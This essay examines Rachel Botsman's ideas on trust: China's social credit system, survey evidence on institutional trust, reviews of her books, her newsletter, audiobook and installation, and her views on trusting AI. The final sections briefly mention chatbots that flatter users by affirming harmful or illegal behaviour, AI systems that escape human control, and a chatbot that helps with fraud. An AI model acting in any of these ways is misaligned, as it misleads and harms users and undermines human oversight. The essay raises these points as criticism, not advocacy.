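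The plan, as she described it, was close to the "reputation dashboard" she had hoped for in 2012, except that the state would control it and it would give each person a single score, an idea she had rejected at the time. Her forecast had changed less than her hopes, and she still thought it inevitable that reputation would become digital and work as a currency. She expected something similar in the West, run by Facebook, Google, Microsoft or Apple.

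She was fair to the plan's supporters. The Chinese people she interviewed often approved of it, because fraud was common and many of them had no credit history. In 2012 she had herself complained about having no usable credit history in Sydney. She found the chapter the hardest to write, partly because Western companies also score people, but out of sight.

The description of a single score for everyone was wrong, or at least premature. According to an October 2016 press report, MCLC's *Social credit system relies on big data*, the government had not announced how it would compile scores or weight different kinds of behaviour. Kobie (2019) wrote in *The complicated truth about China's social credit system* that the system was not as simple as giving everyone a score, and was in some ways worse.

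The 2020 deadline passed without a national score for individuals. China instead has a mix of blacklists, records on companies and local trials, some of which use points. The travel bans came from a court blacklist of people who had not complied with judgments, often over debts, not from a score. Some of the features that most alarmed Western readers, such as the influence of a person's friends, belonged to Sesame Credit, a voluntary scheme run by an affiliate of Alibaba. Botsman's complaint about penalties still holds, since a debtor who cannot take a fast train may find it harder to earn the money to repay.

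### Trusting bots

In the chapter "In Bots We Trust", Botsman discusses whether people should trust automated systems and how to make those systems ethical. Twomey mentions two of the book's warnings, that people can train an AI to be racist and that bots have spread fake news during elections.

Botsman's main point, as she put it in the Sydney interview, is that people used to trust machines to do things and will increasingly trust them to make decisions. She had tried this out at home by giving her three-year-old daughter an Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. At first the girl asked about the weather and requested songs. By the second day she had learned she could order things, and a huge box of blueberries arrived. On the third day she asked the device what she should wear.

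Botsman found the last question the most worrying. Amazon was launching its own fashion brands, so a device that judged outfits could also sell replacements for them. She said a person earns trust by being competent, dependable, caring and well intentioned, but she did not know how anyone could trust the intentions of a machine. In her example, though, the intentions that matter are Amazon's, and the company's reasons for recommending a new pair of shoes are obvious. It would be harder to judge a system whose makers could not explain why it had chosen one answer over another.

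Botsman expected people to trust such systems too quickly. She called the idea that the public would refuse self-driving cars "rubbish", and predicted that a few people would try them and millions would soon follow. She thought the cause was a lack of friction, because a service that works smoothly gives its users no moment to ask whether they should rely on it. She wanted designers to build in reasons to hesitate. One art student had suggested to her a bank that would turn down a new customer's $10,000 and ask for $10 until the bank had proved itself.

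Botsman had less to offer on accountability. When the interviewer brought up German guidelines that held the makers of autonomous vehicles responsible, she asked whether the maker was the programmer or the car company. She doubted that traditional regulation was the answer and hoped "the crowd" would provide one. But courts have long held manufacturers liable for defective products without first identifying which employee was at fault, so traditional institutions were probably better equipped for this than she allowed.

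Botsman also feared that people would come to prefer bots to human beings, who are messy and make mistakes, and said she worried that her daughter would fall in love with a bot. Companion chatbots have since attracted many users, so the worry now looks less eccentric than she expected it to sound.

### Has trust in institutions collapsed?

Botsman's main survey evidence comes from the communications firm Edelman, which asks more than 30,000 people in 28 countries how much they trust government, business, the media and non-governmental organisations. She reports that in 2017 trust in all four was at an "all-time low". The survey had been running for seventeen years, which is a short record to support a claim about the third great trust revolution. In Britain, the share of people who trusted the media fell from 36 to 24 percent in the year of the Brexit referendum. A drop that fast looks more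 like a reaction to events than a slow change in how people trust.

Evidence from longer periods is mixed. In his Washington Examiner review of the book, *In Us We Trust?*, Daniel Sarewitz, a professor of science and society, accepted that Americans have lost confidence in government, the courts, the news media, doctors, schools and banks. But he compared the present with the early 1960s, when the great majority thought their institutions worked well. If the fall began that long ago, neither the 2008 crash nor the smartphone can have started it. The philosopher Onora O'Neill doubts that there has been a general fall. According to Glasp's *Onora O'Neill* (2025), a summary of her 2013 TED talk, she argued that trust, as measured by opinion polls, had stayed fairly stable. Both may be right if they are considering different countries and different questions.

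Botsman told Sydney Business Insights that she was "not a fan" of the headline that trust is in crisis, because repeating it makes people more distrustful. In her view, trust is like energy, which changes form but is never destroyed. She raised this idea as a question in the book, but stated it as fact in interviews with ISACA in 2023 and TIME in 2024.

Nobody has shown that the total amount of trust stays constant, and the long-running General Social Survey suggests otherwise. If trust had simply moved from institutions to strangers, people should have become more likely to say that strangers can be trusted. In the United States, the share who tell the survey that most people can be trusted fell from about 46 percent in 1972 to about a third in the 2010s. The narrower claim that people have come to trust strangers more when using an app is more believable.

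O'Neill's other argument matters more for the book. Andy Haldane, who had also supplied a quotation praising Botsman's book, recalls in *A question of trustworthiness* that O'Neill distinguished trust from trustworthiness in her 2002 BBC Reith lectures and said trustworthiness was what really mattered. More trust is good only if the people receiving it deserve it. In *Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, de Wit therefore asks whether institutions deserve to be trusted, regardless of whether people trust them. O'Neill also warned, in Times Higher Education's *Onora O’Neill*, that judging professionals by metrics creates perverse incentives. Star ratings are metrics too and can create similar incentives, as when Sandys's first guest agreed to leave the mouse out of the review.

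Botsman mostly agrees with O'Neill about the aim. She warns repeatedly that people place too much trust in the wrong places, and she ends the book by telling readers to ask whether a person, a piece of information or a thing deserves their trust. Her theory, however, describes where trust goes and gives readers much less help finding out who deserves it.

In The People Space's article *You can't build trust through transparency*, Botsman argued that companies are wrong to try to win trust by disclosing more. The article opens with Uber, which had published safety reports seven months after one of its self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. She had told the Sydney interviewer that people who need things to be transparent have already given up on trust. That may be true between friends or colleagues, but a pedestrian has no relationship with Uber and never agreed to the test, so a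 safety report is the evidence they need. Botsman also said people needed more information about the intentions behind technology, which companies would also have to disclose.

### Reviews

Management writers liked the book. Wadia, in *Book review*, called it brilliant and gave it 4.5 out of 5 for readers in human resources. Twomey, a consultant, was also favourable and drew a lesson for employers about staff who are afraid to speak up. The publisher's page of praise includes a comment from Airbnb's head of trust and risk management, who was not a neutral judge because the book uses Airbnb as a leading example.

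Sarewitz was scathing, and complained about the metaphors and coinages such as "trust scar" and "trust engineer". His main objection was that distributed trust is not new, because all commerce beyond barter needs strangers to rely on one another. Notaries, standard weights, paper money and railways all made that easier. He called it "frivolous and dangerous" to think that online trade could create the trust a society needs, since people need institutions to debate and settle the ethical questions that Botsman herself says matter most.

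The historical point is good, and it weakens her claim to have found a third age of trust. He is less fair when he says she seems willing to let institutions become obsolete. She wrote that older forms of trust would survive alongside the new one, and much of her book is about the harm platforms do.

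## Newsletter, audio, art and talks on trust in AI since 2018

Botsman's next long work after *Who Can You Trust?* was an audiobook released in 2025. In the years between, she reached the public mostly through a newsletter, podcasts and paid talks. Organisations still hire her to speak about trust, but much of her writing is now about attention and how people think.

### The Rethink newsletter

Her newsletter, Rethink, was running by 2021, when HR Magazine's *HRMI 2021* (2021) described it as fortnightly. It seems to have begun on LinkedIn. When Botsman introduced herself on the publishing platform Substack, some readers replied that they knew her posts from LinkedIn and had followed her from there. *Rethinking the world through a trust lens*, an entry in Reletter's newsletter directory, lists 51 issues of a weekly LinkedIn edition. The Substack edition comes out on Mondays. Each free issue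 offers one idea, often with her own sketches, and paying subscribers get extra material.

The reported number of subscribers has more than doubled since 2021. HR Magazine reported 40,000 that year, and Podcast Business Journal's *LinkedIn Releases First Show* (2022) reported 45,000. A-Speakers, an agency, listed 65,000 at some later date. Rachel Botsman's website listed 85,000 shortly before June 2025, and her London Design Festival biography listed "over 90,000" that year. These figures probably all come from Botsman or her agents. The growth is plausible, but nobody explains whether the totals combine the LinkedIn and Substack lists, which would count some people twice.

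Subscriber counts also don't show how many people read the newsletter. Of the twelve posts in Botsman's Substack archive from 9 June to 18 August 2025, ten had between 5 and 44 likes, one about Leonardo da Vinci's "to-learn list" had 147, and a welcome post showed none. Outsiders can check likes, but they are a poor measure of readership because most people read newsletters in their email and never press the like button.

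Only three of those twelve posts mention trust in the title or subtitle. Others deal with waiting, finishing things and managing attention. The 4 August post gave readers prompts for checking how AI was affecting their thinking, and drew 34 comments, the most of the twelve. On 28 July she wrote about five new reports on trust and concluded that trust "isn't lost" and is finding new paths, repeating her comparison of trust to energy.

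Some of her other essays fit that comparison badly. Botsman's special issue of 31 March 2025, on the World Happiness Report, had a subtitle about trust "unravelling at the most personal levels". The introduction to Botsman (2024), *The vital role trust will play in the AI-powered future of work*, describes trust in leadership, society and each other as "plummeting", though an editor may have written that line.

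The 2024 essay opens in her grandfather's clothes factory in the East End of London, where she sat in a corner as a child sorting buttons. He knew all his employees and the details of their families' lives, and she remembers trust there as simple and bounded by the factory walls. She contrasts this with her own working life forty years later. The factory is a good example of what her 2017 book calls local trust, though she saw it as the owner's granddaughter, and the machinists might have described it differently.

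### Podcasts and radio

In 2022 LinkedIn chose the podcast *Rethink Moments with Rachel Botsman* as the first show on its new podcast network. In each episode a guest, such as the inventor Aza Raskin, revisits an idea or event that changed how people think. The show's address on Apple Podcasts still contains the name of an earlier podcast, *Trust Issues*, so Botsman seems to have reused that podcast's feed.

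Her website also lists her as writer and host of The Trust Shift, a BBC Radio 4 series named after her term for changes in where people place trust. One speaking agency also lists another BBC series, Money, Money, Money, which is not in her own biography.

### How to Trust and Be Trusted

Pushkin Industries, an audio company, released the audiobook *How to Trust and Be Trusted* in January 2025. Kirkus Reviews gives the date as 14 January, while a listing for Botsman (2025) gives 20 January. Botsman reads it herself, and it lasts two hours and 39 minutes, or roughly 24,000 words at a normal reading pace. Pushkin's *How To Trust and Be Trusted* teaches five principles through stories and exercises. Kirkus called it concise and entertaining, with practical tools.

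Her biographies count it as her third book. A-Speakers' older biography lists two books translated into 14 languages, while the London Design Festival's lists three, also translated into 14. Most likely someone changed the number of books and left the rest of the sentence as it was.

The audiobook addresses how to judge whether someone deserves trust and how to deserve it oneself, questions that *Who Can You Trust?* had left fairly open. In one of two interviews explaining her thinking, TED's *How to trust in times of uncertainty* (2025), Botsman said that "speed really is the enemy of trust". People she asks about a bad trust decision often describe hiring someone in a hurry under pressure. She also advised companies to be consistent, saying that a hotel harms itself if it puts all its effort into the guest's arrival and then neglects the middle of the stay.

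In the other interview, with Thought Economics, she objected to the phrase "building trust", because it suggests that one party controls the result. The other person decides whether to give trust, so it can only be earned. She thinks trust most often breaks when people misread each other's intentions and don't check. They then become defensive, later disengaged and finally disenchanted, and she advises stepping in at the first stage. The sequence is easy to remember, but she offers no evidence that people usually go through it in that order. (She also said she had been teaching this for over 18 years, which would mean she began before her first book and long before Oxford.)

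### The four traits

Botsman names four traits that make a person trustworthy: competence and reliability, which concern capability, and empathy and integrity, which concern character. The standard academic model is older and comes from a 1995 paper by the management scholars Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman. They defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone, whether or not one can monitor or control them, and argued that people judge trustworthiness by ability, benevolence and integrity.

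| Botsman's trait | What she means by it | Nearest part of the 1995 model |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Doing the job well | Ability |
| Reliability | Turning up, being on time, not cancelling | No separate part, though consistency counts towards integrity |
| Empathy | Caring about the other person and not putting oneself first | Benevolence |
| Integrity | Having motives that fit the other person's interests | Partly benevolence, since the 1995 paper uses "integrity" for keeping to principles the other person accepts |

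The two definitions of integrity can lead to different answers. A judge may follow rules that a defendant accepts as fair and still send the defendant to prison. The judge has integrity in the 1995 sense, but much less clearly under Botsman's definition.

Her main addition is to treat reliability as a separate trait. This is useful in practice, because a skilled plumber who misses appointments needs different handling from a punctual one who does poor work. It is not a large departure, and Smashing Magazine's *The Psychology Of Trust In AI* (2025) also adapts classic psychological models into four components, for designers of AI products. Botsman told TIME that her definition of trust runs counter to that of many social scientists, who she said think of trust as knowing what another person will do. That is not a fair description of the 1995 paper, which starts from uncertainty, as she does.

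She also uses the traits to explain how to repair trust. In her view, failures of capability are much easier to fix than failures of character. Her example is Samsung, which she says could deal quickly with its melting phones. But in 2016 some of Samsung's replacement phones caught fire too, and the company had to abandon the model. Customers still kept buying Samsung phones, which supports her larger point.

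### Roots of Trust

In June 2025 Botsman showed an installation, Roots of Trust, at the London Design Biennale in Somerset House. It started from the earliest known organisational chart, which the engineer Daniel McCallum created in 1855 for a New York railroad. According to Dezeen's *Ten standout pavilions from the 2025 London Design Biennale* (2025), the chart had never been shown publicly before. McCallum drew the company as a tree, with its leaders as roots supporting the workers. Design Pataki's *Must-See Moments At The London Design Biennale 2025* (2025) described the hierarchy in Botsman's version as "a living system".

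The work brings her back to the fine art she studied at Oxford. According to her website, she reimagines historical artefacts to question people's relationship with work and each other. On Substack, she mentioned starting a graduate programme in landscape design at Kew. "I don't design objects. I design ways of seeing," she wrote in PRINT Magazine's *Rachel Botsman Reimagines Power in ‘Roots of Trust’*. Dezeen calls her a British designer, a title that does not appear in A-Speakers' older biography.

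McCallum is an odd choice to represent the idea, however. Although his drawing put the managers at the bottom, they were just as watchful. His principles for running the railroad included daily reports and prompt notice of every dereliction of duty.

During the Biennale, Botsman also joined a panel on whether people can design trust into systems and spaces, listed for 11 June in London Design Festival's *Glass Walls* (2025). The organisers linked the installation to her 2017 book.

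### Her position on AI

Botsman now argues that "should we trust AI?" is the wrong question and that people should ask when a system is trustworthy. The wording comes from the outline of a talk offered by Leading Authorities, a speaking agency. The argument applies Onora O'Neill's distinction between trust and trustworthiness to machines. Botsman made a similar point to TIME in 2024, saying that people should follow any question about trusting AI with "to do what?" Teaching and healthcare, for example, need different kinds of trust.

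She gave her fullest explanation to Chris Duffy, host of the TED podcast. She said people once mostly trusted other people, but now often cannot tell whether they are trusting a "who" or a "what". She used cars to show how more automation requires more trust. The driver of an ordinary car trusts the indicator to light up. With parking assistance, drivers begin to trust the car's spatial judgement over their own, and in a fully autonomous car they have to trust its decisions when lives are at risk.

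She had wanted to believe that AI was incapable of empathy, but now thinks a system can recognise that a patient is anxious and write a suitable reply, even though it feels nothing. She sees an advantage in this, since doctors and therapists burn out partly because they absorb other people's distress. AI could recognise and respond to that distress, leaving people free for care that needs a human being. She said research showed that patients found such replies more empathetic, but did not name any studies.

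Duffy wondered whether doctors would end up reciting sympathetic lines and leaving the room. Botsman shared some of this worry, and had noticed that people who study AI closely were starting to speak faster and more artificially. She told Thought Economics about "trust loops", in which one person reveals something and the other acknowledges it and perhaps responds in kind. AI tools complete these loops immediately, and she fears that people are getting too little practice with each other. A doctor who leaves the acknowledging and responding to a machine would lose that practice.

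### The AI Trust Matrix

In the same talk, Botsman introduces an AI Trust Matrix, meant to show how trustworthy different systems are, and "four dimensions" that decide whether a system earns or loses confidence. The outlines from Leading Authorities and Celebrity Speakers do not name the dimensions. They may be her four traits, because she was applying a similar list to technology soon after the 2017 book. In a talk from that period, according to TalentCulture, she said people must trust a technology's competence, reliability, intentions and integrity.

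If the traits are the dimensions, they would apply roughly like this when someone asks ChatGPT about a worrying symptom. ChatGPT's competence depends on the question, and a patient without medical training usually can't check the answer. Its reliability is even harder to judge from one conversation, because the user doesn't see what ChatGPT would have told someone who described the same symptom differently.

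ChatGPT would do well on empathy by Botsman's revised standard. But Wits University's article *Trust* (August 2026) cites studies suggesting that users mostly prefer agreeable chatbots, even ones that affirm harmful or illegal behaviour. The agreeableness that wins users' confidence may therefore make the advice worse. ChatGPT's integrity depends largely on its maker, OpenAI, and on what the company gains when people keep coming back. Schneier (2025) argues in *AI and Trust* that people regularly confuse trust between persons with social trust, which is about reliability and predictability, and that the corporations controlling AI will exploit this confusion. Scoring software on empathy could add to it.

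Botsman told TIME that she trusts AI for information but not yet for decisions about her health or money. This is a sensible way to decide when to trust AI, but information and decisions are hard to separate. A patient who asks AI about a dose and then takes it has relied on AI for a health decision.

No published study appears to support the matrix, and neither agency's outline mentions how to score systems. The outline also conflates earning confidence with being trustworthy. In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, a research review, Everett, Claessens and colleagues distinguish between trustworthiness, trust and trusting behaviour. Until Botsman publishes the dimensions and some results, the matrix is best treated as a prompt for discussion among managers.

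Botsman has doubts about transparency, which she told TIME only lowers the need for trust. A Substack reader who runs the design firm Artefact objected that a driverless car could tell its passenger it had detected construction workers ahead. The passenger still wouldn't know whether the car would avoid them, but would have better grounds for confidence. The objection seems right, and it matters more now that Botsman wants people to ask when a system is trustworthy, because they can hardly answer without error rates and test results.

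Her advice to employers raises a similar problem. According to the organiser's description of her October 2025 talk at an Atlassian event, AI is becoming more like a teammate, and leading by control no longer works at scale. Trusting employees can work partly because they notice the trust and respond to it, but software has no such reason to behave better when its manager stops checking it.

Botsman came closest to stating a view on regulation in the TIME interview, where she said that institutions need both guardrails and better behaviour, but that regulation does not always restore confidence. She did not say which rules she would support. She welcomed business leaders' hesitation about AI as a "trust pause", and praised the humility of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for a sign above his desk reading "no one knows what happens next". One could as easily take the sign as a reason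 for outside supervision.

She also does not discuss severe risks in these interviews, such as AI-assisted attacks or systems that escape human control. The four traits do not cover such risks because they concern what a system does for the person relying on it. A fraudster would rate a chatbot highly if it helped competently and reliably with fraud. Jim Minifie had found the same gap in Airbnb's ratings, which leave out neighbours.
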